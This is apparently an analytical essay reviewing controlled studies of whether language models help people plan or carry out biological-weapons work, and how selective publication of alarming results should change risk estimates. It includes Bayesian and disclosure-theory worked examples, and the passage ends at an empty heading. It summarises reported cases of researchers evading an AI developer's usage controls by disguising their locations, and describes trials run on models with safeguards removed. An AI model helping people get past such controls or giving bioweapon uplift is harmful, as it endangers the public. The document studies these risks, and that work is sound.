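That autumn, a blogger traced the biological citations in a policy paper that argued against openly releasing the most capable models. A surprising number led back to the students' experiment, and others to company statements that gave conclusions without data. After a few web searches, the blogger thought most of the worrying material was easy to find online. A forum user shared the critique under the title *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* and agreed that policy papers were making overconfident claims and citing work that did not support them.

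One of Gopal's co-authors replied that the team had discussed adding a group with only a search engine but decided against it. The co-author accepted that the paper did not show that current models increased the risk. The team was mainly concerned about future models, which might act less like a search engine and more like a cheap expert tutor. The critique had already argued that an experiment on a current model does little to support a claim about future ones. Later studies have partly confirmed the prediction, at least for written tasks, but the 2023 experiments were poor evidence for it.

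A SecureBio employee suggested that the public case also looked thin because people in the field often hold evidence they think is too dangerous to share. The blogger answered that an organisation that wants new laws because of secret evidence has to be especially careful with the evidence it does show. Secrecy did not stop the main findings from being published, however. Gopal and colleagues left out most of the details of how someone would obtain the virus, but they published their conclusion.

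### A tally of the controlled studies

A count can start from a literature review posted on a discussion forum in May 2026. The reviewer found 20 papers on AI and biology and counted 11 trials that compared people with and without AI. The review's table lists RAND's and OpenAI's studies twice each, under different levels of expertise, so it covers nine separate studies.

Some entries also conflict with the original reports. The reviewer swaps RAND's two models, reporting that LLM A lowered scores and LLM B raised them. The reviewer also writes that AI significantly improved performance on one laboratory task in the trial by Hong and colleagues, but the improvement was significant only among people who attended nearly every session. For a trial of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the reviewer counts 33 participants, but five of these were runs in which the model worked alone.

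At least three of Anthropic's controlled trials are missing from the review. One tested Claude 3 in 2024, and Anthropic reported "minor uplift". Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the other two, a planning trial of the Claude 4 models and a 2024 pilot in a real laboratory with only eight people. Everyone in the pilot did surprisingly well, including the people without AI, and Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift.

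The table adds these three trials and the two uncontrolled papers from 2023 to the review's nine trials. "Large benefit" means people with AI scored far better on the study's overall measure.

| Published | Publisher and test | Participants | Result | Main things withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Soice and colleagues, attack planning | 9 to 12 students, no control | Alarming, but not a measure of uplift | Unclear |
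| 2023 | Gopal and colleagues, obtaining a virus | People with some biology, no control | Alarming, but not a measure of uplift | Most details of the route |
| Jan 2024 | RAND, attack planning | 12 teams, 4 without AI | Null, AI teams slightly behind | Models' names, plans, chat logs |
| Jan 2024 | OpenAI, written tasks with GPT-4 | 100 people, half without AI | Null, AI groups slightly ahead | Full tasks, marking scheme |
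| 2024 | Anthropic, Claude 3 | Number not given | Small benefit | Sample size, significance, methods |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic, attack planning | Novices | Small benefit | Plans |
| Mar 2025 | Esvelt, predicting an unpublished threat | 12 people, 2 without AI | Null, AI group behind | Little |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, attack planning with Claude 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Large benefit | Plans, full marking scheme |
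| Sept 2025 | Anthropic, laboratory pilot from 2024 | 8 people | Null | Scores, details of tasks |
| Nov 2025 | Anthropic, virology protocols with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 with AI, 11 without | Large benefit | Protocols, full marking scheme |
| Dec 2025 | Los Alamos, laboratory pilot | 10 people, half without AI | Null, AI group ahead | Little |
| Feb 2026 | Active Site, laboratory trial | 153 people | Null on the main measure | Chat logs, notebooks |
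| Feb 2026 | Scale AI and SecureBio, biology questions and coding | 57 novices | Large benefit | Hazardous detail |
| 2026 | Anthropic, virology protocols with Claude Mythos Preview | 22 with AI, 6 without | Large benefit | Protocols, full marking scheme |

Of the 12 controlled studies, six were null, two found a small benefit and four found a large one. These labels involve some judgement, and counting the two small benefits as alarming would make six alarming studies and six null ones. On either count, the strongest version of the claim is wrong.

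Anthropic ran six of the 12 studies, including three of the four that found a large benefit. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares what seven developers had reported by that July, lists a trial of this kind only for Anthropic. The comparison seems to cover only the developers' latest models, since it omits OpenAI's 2024 study. If Anthropic had stopped publishing its trials, the public record would look far more reassuring.

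The type of task also matters. All four large benefits came from written or computer-based work, and all three laboratory studies were null. Two of those laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer.

Publishers mostly withheld the same material (plans, tasks and marking schemes) whatever the result. They gave numbers or charts for all four large benefits, whereas Anthropic gave no scores in its account of the null laboratory pilot. Among the published studies, there is no sign that publishers gave less detail about alarming results, although the Frontier Model Forum's guideline would have allowed them to.

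### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, ran the February 2026 study with SecureBio. Participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, and some tasks took up to 13 hours. They could use several leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

The novices were in two groups. The 47 people with technical backgrounds did the long coding and design tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, and most did a single task. The other ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and answered shorter questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Comparing each person's work in both conditions removes the effect of differences in ability, but the results on six of the eight task sets come from only these ten people.

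*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports as its headline result that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. Novices without AI got about 5% of answers right, which is odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives about 18% right, so the share of right answers with AI was about three and a half times as high but still only about 18%.

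The gain varied by task. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, and on a test about human pathogens it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%. The exception was a long virology design task, where people with AI scored 53.4%, compared with 58.2% for those without it. The researchers had given everyone a key published paper for that task, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage because nobody had to search the literature. If so, much of the help on other tasks may have come from finding the right information. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models refused some requests, so this exception is weak evidence.

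Two of the study's more striking claims need qualifying. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests both groups took, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. In their written comments, 89.6% of people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. The researchers report this as the share who had little difficulty, but some of them may have met refusals without mentioning it.

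The study is still good evidence that mid-2025 models helped novices substantially with difficult biology questions. It doesn't conflict with the null result from Active Site, which gave novices models from the same period and asked them to do physical laboratory work.

The paper also explains why the researchers published the result, which is unusual. They describe it as an attention hazard, since it tells readers that AI can stand in for expertise that used to be a barrier, but they decided that concealing it would do more harm by hiding a fast-changing risk from the people who need to prepare for it. They left out operational detail and published the conclusion, the effect size and the interval. At least one research team has therefore considered whether to withhold an alarming result, a choice that might skew the published record, and decided to publish.

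### Trials in system cards

Anthropic's planning trials resemble RAND's study. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute reports that the participants were contractors and that Deloitte, the consultancy that bought Gryphon Scientific in 2024, graded their plans.

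People using the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training. Anthropic contrasts the higher scores with RAND's null finding and attributes the difference to better models. That is plausible, but testing the models without safeguards probably contributed too, since refusals had frustrated RAND's teams.

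In late 2025, Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Opus 4.5 with people who had doctorates in biology. Participants who used the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction task as those with only the internet, according to the May 2026 review. The review does not mark the difference as statistically significant, and with 21 participants the true ratio could be well above or below two.

The trial of Claude Mythos Preview set a similar task, writing a complete laboratory protocol within 16 hours. Six people had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Markers scored the protocols on a 96-point scheme and checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure. Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than people with only the internet. The May 2026 review gives average scores,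 out of 1, of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with only the internet, a ratio of about 1.7.

By a stricter measure, the trial found no uplift, because nobody in any group produced a complete protocol. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, but Anthropic had decided that anything below 1.8 would be notable. The trial is therefore alarming if judged by comparing scores but reassuring if judged by whether anyone succeeded.

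Such small groups also give erratic results. People with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while people in the earlier trial averaged 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Chance could explain the whole difference, though part of it may be because the earlier participants had four days instead of three to fit in their 16 hours.

In another test of Mythos Preview, ten people with doctorates used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario. Graders found no plan that both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial too, but mentions no control group, so it is not in the table.

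Public conclusions about later models have become less reassuring. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By the time it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was already treating several of its models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, an alarming headline finding that it published about its own products.

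### Alarming evidence of other kinds

Several prominent publications add to public concern without measuring uplift. According to the May 2026 review, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 report on trends in frontier AI presented signs that models had overtaken scientists with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments and could increasingly automate parts of sensitive laboratory work. These findings compare models with experts, rather than people who have a model with people who don't. The tally of government results is also incomplete, because the table leaves out the institute's laboratory studies with participants.

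In a 2025 paper for RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that current models already increase the risk of biological weapons. Their evidence comes from historical cases and their own questioning of chatbots, with no internet-only group for comparison. The paper counts as an alarming publication but doesn't add a measurement to the table.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) contains a different kind of evidence, about how people were using its models. It includes five cases of scientists whose work could have supported biological weapons. Some of the work involved making viruses more harmful, and some involved redesigning toxins. The users were in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service and had disguised their locations.

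The amount of help varied. In one case, a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models, and Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. In a third, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour. These cases don't measure uplift, because nobody knows what the scientists would have done without Claude, and most of them probably already had considerable expertise.

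Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It presents the cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern evade its controls, and "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". It also gives some idea of how unusual the cases are. Its search of 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

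The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, along with many technical details. One reason, unrelated to information hazards, was that identifying the scientists could put them in danger.

### Pressures in both directions

Journalists tend to make alarming findings sound worse. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which goes well beyond what Anthropic reported. The New York Times was more careful. Volz's article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." But it also quotes a former US defence official who had reviewed the report in advance and called the users "state-sponsored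 biological weapons developers".

A company can also benefit from publishing alarming findings. The five cases show Anthropic catching misuse that its rivals had not reported, and they support its view that only vetted users should have access to the most powerful biological tools. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. The report also came out two days after an Anthropic researcher resigned over concerns that AI companies were not acting responsibly. The timing is not proof of motive, since the report covered eight months of activity and continued an existing series.

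Funders are another possible influence. In the 2023 critique, the blogger pointed out that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety and biosecurity, had supported many of the groups behind the alarming papers, and suggested that it had either overseen the research badly or got the conclusions it wanted. In the comments, an employee of another group funded by Open Philanthropy could recall only one project that it had asked for. Another commenter pointed to a paper, also funded by Open Philanthropy, that argued AI was not an important contributor to biological risk.

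Funders who worry about pandemics have also paid for studies that produced null results. Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, joined AI developers in sponsoring a large laboratory study that appears to have been the Active Site trial. A funder's concerns may still affect which questions researchers ask and whether they include a control group. Researchers and journals also usually prefer positive findings, which makes a threefold improvement easier to publish than a null result from eight people.

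Developers also have a strong interest in reassuring results, because they use these tests to decide whether they can release a model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not replace the experts needed to create a novel weapon. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed with that conclusion based on the public evidence. But they were concerned that it depended on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed chemical weapons. Anthropic had let outsiders examine a version of the model for other kinds of risk, but it reported no outside check for chemical and biological risks.

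These commercial interests favour results in which a model gives substantial help but stays below the danger threshold, because the developer can then present itself as candid and still sell the product with safeguards. All three of Anthropic's large benefits fit that description. A result that kept a model off the market would serve neither purpose, and it could easily stay private under the disclosure promises developers had made by 2026. The published alarming results may therefore leave out the most extreme ones.

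### How reviews inherit the gaps

A review of only public studies will reproduce any skew in what publishers release. Readers may then treat the review as further evidence, although it contains no new experiments.

A December 2024 review of the public evidence by Peppin and colleagues shows how this can happen. They found four studies of chatbots and biological attacks: Soice's uncontrolled experiment, RAND's study, OpenAI's study and the Claude 3 trial. They concluded, fairly given those four studies, that current models did not pose an immediate risk, but they warned against using this conclusion to dismiss future risks.

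Their summary slightly overstates their evidence, though. In the caption to their table, they state that every study with an internet-only comparison found a non-significant increase in risk, but the table lists the significance of the Claude 3 result as unclear because Anthropic had not reported it.

The four studies were not independent either. Gryphon Scientific took part in three of them, as Peppin and colleagues point out, so a weakness in its tasks or marking could have affected most of the evidence. Peppin and colleagues also cite a US commission that reached the same conclusion in January 2024, but that was a judgement rather than another experiment. They cite Casagrande's Senate statement for the idea that chatbots could help attackers, but their table of studies omits Gryphon's more alarming tests for Anthropic, which the statement describes. Leaving those tests out was defensible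 because they had no control group, but it shows how a sensible rule for including studies can remove alarming evidence.

Several of the reviewers worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop AI models and have a commercial interest in light regulation. That is a reason to check their work, and SecureBio's opposite interest is a reason to check its work too. The reviewers' main conclusion holds up for the studies they had.

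The review went out of date quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* contrasts it with OpenAI's position four months later, when the company thought its models were approaching its "high" risk level, and describes this as a reversal. But OpenAI was assessing newer models, so both judgements could have been right when they appeared.

The May 2026 review includes RAND's and OpenAI's studies again, so the two reviews partly count the same evidence. The reviewer found significant benefits for novices and experts on written tasks, but still reached a reassuring conclusion because no group could yet reliably create a threat with AI. In 2024, reviewers could argue that nobody had shown a significant benefit, but by 2026 the reassuring argument depended on the benefit being too small to be dangerous.

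### Before and after 2024

None of the three controlled studies in the table up to the end of 2024 found a large benefit, but four of the nine since then did. If those four were distributed at random among the 12 studies, all of them would fall in the later period about 25% of the time, so the counts alone are weak evidence of a change.

Anthropic kept publishing as its results became more alarming. It reported a small benefit for Claude 3 in 2024 and another in March 2025, then large ones for Claude 4, Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The simplest explanation for the increase is that the models improved, but Anthropic also changed the tasks and the participants.

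For written tasks, the published record leaned towards reassurance in 2024 but no longer does. This change does not show that anyone withheld alarming results before 2025, because the models of the time may not have produced any. There are only three laboratory results. They still lean towards reassurance, but small samples, unsuitable tasks and older models could easily explain that.

For most developers, there is too little evidence to draw a conclusion either way. An average of the published trials mostly reflects Claude and a company that chose to publish. Applying that average to a model from Meta, xAI or DeepSeek assumes that their unpublished results, if they have any, would be similar.

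## Calculating how much withholding should change an estimate

Readers who suspect that publishers withhold alarming results can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much that withholding should change their estimate of the risk. The answer depends on what they knew before any results were published, and for some published null results, withholding should not change the estimate.

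### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 (even odds) and 80% is odds of 4. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of the claim, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The probability of the claim equals its odds divided by one plus its odds.

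From here on, we use an invented example in which AI gives either substantial uplift or none, and the reader starts with even odds. Every study has a power of 0.3, so if the uplift is real, 30% of studies find a significant gain (a positive result) and 70% are null. If there is no uplift, 5% still find a gain by chance and 95% are null. Publishers release 90% of null results and a share q of positive ones. Publication doesn't depend on the result when q is 0.9, but when q is 0.3, publishers withhold 70% of positive results.

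A power of 0.3 is realistic, since the Active Site trial's power was only slightly higher. Nobody has measured q for uplift studies, but it is above zero because some alarming results have been published.

### A published null from a study readers knew about

Suppose a laboratory announces a study, runs it and publishes a null result. If AI gives uplift, the probability of this is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The likelihood ratio is 0.63 / 0.855 = 0.74, which lowers the probability of uplift from 50% to 42%.

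The calculation does not use q, and the 0.9 cancels, leaving 0.7 / 0.95. The laboratory did not get a positive result, so what it would have done with one is irrelevant. A null from a secretive publisher should therefore change an estimate exactly as much as an equally good null from an open one. RAND's January 2024 study fits this case fairly well because RAND had announced the comparison three months earlier. Readers can use the published result without guessing what RAND would have done with a different one.

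The null was weak evidence because the study would usually have missed a real effect. With a power of 0.8, the ratio would be 0.2 / 0.95 = 0.21, and the probability of uplift would fall to 17%. A published positive has a ratio of 0.3 / 0.05 = 6, which also doesn't depend on q, so it takes about six of these low-powered nulls to cancel one positive.

All this assumes that readers would have heard of the study whatever it found. If they know of it only because it was published, they need the share of published studies that are null. At q = 0.3, that share is 87.5% if AI gives uplift (0.63 out of 0.72) and 98.3% if it doesn't (0.855 out of 0.87). The ratio is then 0.89 instead of 0.74, and the probability of uplift falls only to 47%. At q = 0, every published study is null whether or not AI gives uplift, so another null is not evidence either way.

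### Silence from a known study

Now suppose that the laboratory announces the study and never reports a result. There are two ways for this to happen. The result may have been null and unpublished, or positive and unpublished. With q = 0.3, the probabilities are:

- if AI gives uplift, 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.28
- if AI gives no uplift, 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.13

Dividing 0.28 by 0.13 gives a likelihood ratio of 2.15, so the silence raises the probability of uplift from 50% to 68%. The table compares silence with the other things that could have happened to the same study.

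| What readers see (q = 0.3) | Probability if AI gives uplift | Probability if it gives none | Likelihood ratio | Probability of uplift afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published null | 0.63 | 0.855 | 0.74 | 42% |
| Published positive | 0.09 | 0.015 | 6 | 86% |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.13 | 2.15 | 68% |

If publishers released positives as often as nulls, silence would have a probability of 0.1 either way, so the ratio would be 1. If they never released a positive, the ratio would be 2.55, not much higher than 2.15.

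The ratio is more sensitive to how often null results go unpublished. If publishers release only half of them, then at q = 0.3 the probabilities of silence become 0.56 and 0.51, and the ratio drops to 1.10. Political science journals rarely publish null results, but Briggs and colleagues found that journals were somewhat more accepting of them when the study was a randomised experiment or the researchers had registered their plan in advance. Uplift studies are randomised experiments, so a high publication rate for null results is plausible, but 90% is still a guess.

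Silence is also weaker evidence early on. If only a third of the results that will eventually appear have come out after six months, the probabilities of silence at that point are 0.76 and 0.71, a ratio of 1.07. A six-month gap is mostly ordinary delay and should barely change the estimate.

### Three published nulls and an unknown number of studies

Readers usually don't have a complete list of studies. Suppose they see three published nulls and no published positives, and think that about five studies took place. The Poisson distribution is a standard way to describe the number of studies. It gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently and their average number is known. For an average of m, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−m) × m^k / k!, where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

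The Poisson distribution has a convenient property. If each study independently falls into a category, such as "null and published", the number in each category also follows a Poisson distribution, and the counts don't affect one another. The averages are:

| | If AI gives uplift | If it gives none |
|---|---|---|
| Published nulls | 5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 3.15 | 5 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 4.275 |
| Published positives | 5 × 0.3 × q = 1.5q | 5 × 0.05 × q = 0.25q |

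The probability of seeing three nulls and no positives is therefore:

- if AI gives uplift, e^(−3.15) × 3.15³ / 6 × e^(−1.5q)
- if it gives none, e^(−4.275) × 4.275³ / 6 × e^(−0.25q)

Dividing one by the other cancels the sixes. The fraction 3.15 / 4.275 is the familiar 0.7 / 0.95, and collecting the exponents gives:

likelihood ratio = (0.7 / 0.95)³ × e^(5 × (0.225 − 0.25q))

The cubed term equals 0.40 and measures the evidence from the three nulls alone. The exponential corrects for results that may be missing, and it has no effect when nulls and positives are published at the same rate. Its exponent can also be written as 5 × 0.25 × (0.9 − q), where 5 is the expected number of studies, 0.25 is how much more often a study comes out positive when uplift is real, and 0.9 − q is the gap between the publication rates for nulls and positives.

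| Share of positives published (q) | Value of the three nulls | Correction | Likelihood ratio | Probability of uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 2.12 | 0.85 | 46% |
| 0 | 0.40 | 3.08 | 1.23 | 55% |

At q = 0.3, the correction removes most of the reassurance. At q = 0, three published nulls and no other results slightly raise, rather than lower, the probability of uplift, because three is closer to the roughly 3.2 published nulls readers would expect if AI gave uplift than to the 4.3 or so they would expect if it didn't. The nulls raise the probability only if publishers release fewer than about 17% of positive results.

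The correction can also lower the probability of uplift. Under ordinary publication bias, with publishers releasing 30% of null results and 90% of positive ones, the correction is 0.47 and the probability falls to 16%. The same three papers are then much more reassuring than they look, because several similar null results probably went unpublished.

The result depends heavily on the guess of five studies. At q = 0.3, the probability of uplift is 39% with an average of three studies and 64% with an average of ten. But an average of ten fits the record badly, because three or fewer published nulls would then appear only about 13% of the time if AI gave uplift and 3% of the time if it didn't. A reader should therefore doubt that average before accepting the 64%. Someone with no idea how many studies took place can use the ratio for studies known only through publication. At q = 0.3 that ratio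 is 0.89³ = 0.71, which gives a 41% probability of uplift, and at q = 0 the probability is exactly 50%. If the number of studies is unknown, withholding can erase the evidence the three nulls provide against uplift, but it can't turn them into evidence for it.

The example does not account for the size of real uplift, which could be small, moderate or large, or for how uplift differs between written and laboratory tasks. It treats the studies as independent, although a shared contractor or marking scheme can cause errors in several of them at once. It also assumes that publishers decide what to release based only on whether a result is significant, and that q is the same for every publisher. A more realistic model would use a separate q for each one.

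The final estimate also depends on the starting probability. Someone who starts at 20% instead of 50% ends up at 9%, 17% or 24% for the three values of q. Analysts can avoid an argument about starting points by reporting the likelihood ratio and letting readers apply it to their own odds.

### What economists say silence means

So far q has been a given number. Economists have asked what someone with a stake in the outcome would choose to reveal, and what others should conclude from silence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analyses a seller who can leave out facts about a product but can't lie. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer regards any omission with "extreme skepticism" and the seller does best to reveal everything. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

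Suppose an AI developer's test produces a reassurance score from 0 (very alarming) to 100 (very reassuring), with every score equally likely, and the developer wants readers to believe the score is high. If readers assumed that developers who stayed silent had an average score of 50, every developer with a score above 50 would publish. The silent developers would then have scores between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so those with scores above 25 would publish too. Readers would lower their guess again, and this process, which economists call unravelling, would continue until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing.

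Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. If a system card contained five of 20 results, a reader following this rule would assume that the other 15 were no more reassuring than the least reassuring of the five. This assumption is fair only if the developer picked the five to make a good impression.

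Unravelling stops when disclosure harms whoever discloses. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of this research, describes a model first published in 1983 in which a company that reveals information also helps its competitors. In the reassurance example, suppose that publishing does a developer as much harm as losing 10 points. A developer with a score of 20 then gets a net 10 by publishing. It also gets 10 by staying silent, because readers who know that all scores below 20 go unpublished will assume an average of 10. So only developers scoring above 20 publish. Silence still suggests a low score, but readers can't tell a 19 from a 0. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015), a set of lecture slides on the 1983 model, explains that the withheld news may be bad, or good but not good enough to outweigh the harm of disclosing it.

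When publishing has a higher cost, more results stay private. A cost of 20 points would keep every score below 40 private, and at 50 points nobody would publish, so readers would learn nothing from silence. Zhu adds that costs may fall over time, which could explain why some companies report late rather than never. A manager may also delay bad news, hoping to have good news to release with it. A developer that holds back an alarming result until it has built a new safeguard would be doing something similar.

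A developer may also have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information they could reveal without harming the company. Verrecchia credits this paper and a later one by Jung and Kwon with the answer that outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information. Suppose again that publishing is free, but one developer in five never ran the test and can't prove that it didn't. Developers with scores below about 31 can now stay silent and pass for developers that never tested. About 55% of the silent developers would be hiding a low score, and 45% would have no score. In mid-2025, several developers had disclosed no biological tests, and readers couldn't tell whether they had run any.

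Fear of information hazards differs from other disclosure costs because it is greatest for the most alarming results, and the harm would fall mainly on the public. A publisher with no interest in looking good might still stay silent for this reason. Verrecchia notes that disclosure costs may vary with the news, and readers can still draw conclusions from silence when they do. If people know that a publisher withholds only alarming results, its silence after an announced study lets attackers as well as policymakers infer that the result was alarming. In the worked example, silence is uninformative only if publishers withhold null results as often as positive ones.

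Readers are often less suspicious than the theory predicts. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes experiments in which people with private information revealed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many recipients were too trusting about the withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of uplift studies get very little feedback, since withheld results seldom surface later.

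These models are better for working out the direction of a correction than its size. Verrecchia warns that their results are highly sensitive to the modelling assumptions, and some predictions in the literature contradict one another.

### Selection models

Statisticians can use selection models to correct for selective publication. A selection model covers all the studies, published or not, and includes a function that gives the probability that each possible result is published. *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2019) shows how to correct the distortion when that function is known. It measures each result by its z-value, the estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of its typical random error). Results with z-values above 1.96 or below −1.96 are statistically significant.

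Suppose a published study found a gain from AI of one standard error, which is a null result, and readers know of the study only because it was published. Suppose also that publishers release significant gains a third as often as other results, as they do at q = 0.3. Andrews and Kasy's method estimates the true effect as the value at which a published result would be equally likely to fall above or below one standard error. That value is about 1.18 standard errors. It would be about 1.34 if publishers never released a significant gain, so even extreme withholding raises this particular estimate by only about a third of a standard error, much less than the study's random error.

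This correction depends only on relative publication rates. Rates of 0.9 and 0.3 give the same answer as 0.6 and 0.2, because scaling all the rates by the same factor leaves the mix of published results unchanged. Andrews and Kasy point out that the overall scale also can't be estimated without data on unpublished results. The calculation for silence does depend on the scale, and with rates of 0.6 and 0.2, silence from a known study would have a ratio of 1.24 instead of 2.15.

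Researchers can estimate an unknown publication function in two ways, one of which uses systematic replications. If publication did not depend on the results and the replications were the same size as the originals, significant originals with non-significant replications would be about as common as the reverse. An excess of the first kind indicates selection. For 18 economics experiments, Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones. Correcting for this selection raised the number of confidence intervals that included zero from two of the 18 to 12.

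The other way is to compare precise studies with imprecise ones. This assumes that both kinds measure similar true effects, so the imprecise studies should show the same pattern with more scatter. Andrews and Kasy estimated that significant negative findings about the effect of minimum wages on employment were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

Neither method would work well for uplift yet. The published studies used different models, tasks and participants, so they aren't replications of one another. Precision also varies with the type of task, because the largest trial tested laboratory work and many of the small ones tested written work. A difference in results between precise and imprecise studies could therefore come from the type of task rather than from unpublished null results.

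### Reversing tools built for missing nulls

Most correction methods assume that the missing results are null. Researchers often draw a funnel plot, which plots each study's effect against its precision, and look for a gap where small studies with weak effects should be. The trim-and-fill method estimates how many studies would fill that gap and adds them, which lowers the average effect. If alarming uplift results are missing instead, lowering the average makes the error worse. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cautions that funnel plots can be lopsided for reasons other than selective publication and can lead to very subjective conclusions.

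Some tools are easy to reverse. If a method assumes that publishers prefer larger effects, an analyst can change the sign of every effect, run the method and change the signs back. That won't work if the method assumes a preference for significance in either direction, because a significant result is still significant with its sign changed. The analyst instead has to rewrite the publication function so that significant gains are less likely to be published. This is simple in Andrews and Kasy's model, because the function can take almost any shape. Some software lets users specify the side on which they expect selection bias, such as the program Schwarzer documents in *orbbound*.

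The fail-safe number, which is meant to show how many unpublished studies averaging no effect would cancel a significant finding, also needs rethinking. Schonemann and Scargle (2008) recount Scargle's earlier conclusion that the usual formula can't be correct because of one of its central assumptions. For reassuring uplift results, it is more useful to calculate how many hidden positives would cancel the published nulls. In the worked example, the three nulls have a combined ratio of 0.40 and a single positive has a ratio of 6. One hidden positive would therefore more than cancel the nulls, raising the ratio to 2.4, or a 71% probability of uplift. This measures how fragile the nulls are and does not show that any hidden positive exists.

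### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who doesn't trust any particular publication function can ask how wrong the average could be under the worst one. Copas and Jackson worked out an answer in 2004, which Hu and colleagues restate. For N published studies and M hidden ones, let p = N / (N + M) be the published share. If all the studies are equally precise, then:

largest possible bias = σ × φ(z) / p

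Here σ is the standard error of one study, increased if true effects differ between studies. The point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it is z, and φ(z) is the curve's height there. In the worst case, publishers release only the lowest share p of uplift results and hide the rest, so the published average falls below the true average by σ times φ(z) / p.

Suppose three published trials each have a standard error of 10 percentage points and find an average gain of 3 points from AI. The ordinary 95% interval runs from about 8 points worse to 14 points better. Withholding one study could have lowered the published average by at most 4.2 points, withholding two by 6.4, and withholding three by 8.0. With two hidden studies, the corrected average could be as high as 9.4 points, and the top of the interval would move from about 14 to about 21. The formula also applies in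 the other direction, so if the hidden studies were the least alarming ones, the corrected average could be as low as −3.4 points.

The number of hidden studies has to come from another source, such as a list of announced tests that never produced a paper. The bound also describes an extreme case without giving its probability, so it is more useful as a stress test than as an estimate.

Copas and Jackson assume that more precise studies are at least as likely to be published as less precise ones. This is reasonable in most fields, since large studies are harder to ignore. But Hu and colleagues show that the assumption can fail when publication depends on the t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error). They propose a numerically calculated bound that covers a wider range of publication rules.

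The assumption is especially doubtful if publishers withhold alarming results. When uplift is real, a large study is more likely to detect it and so more likely to stay private. At q = 0.3, a study with power 0.3 has a 72% chance of publication (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one with power 0.8 has a 42% chance (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3). The hidden studies would then be the best ones, and the Copas-Jackson bound might be too small.

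### Ways to over-correct

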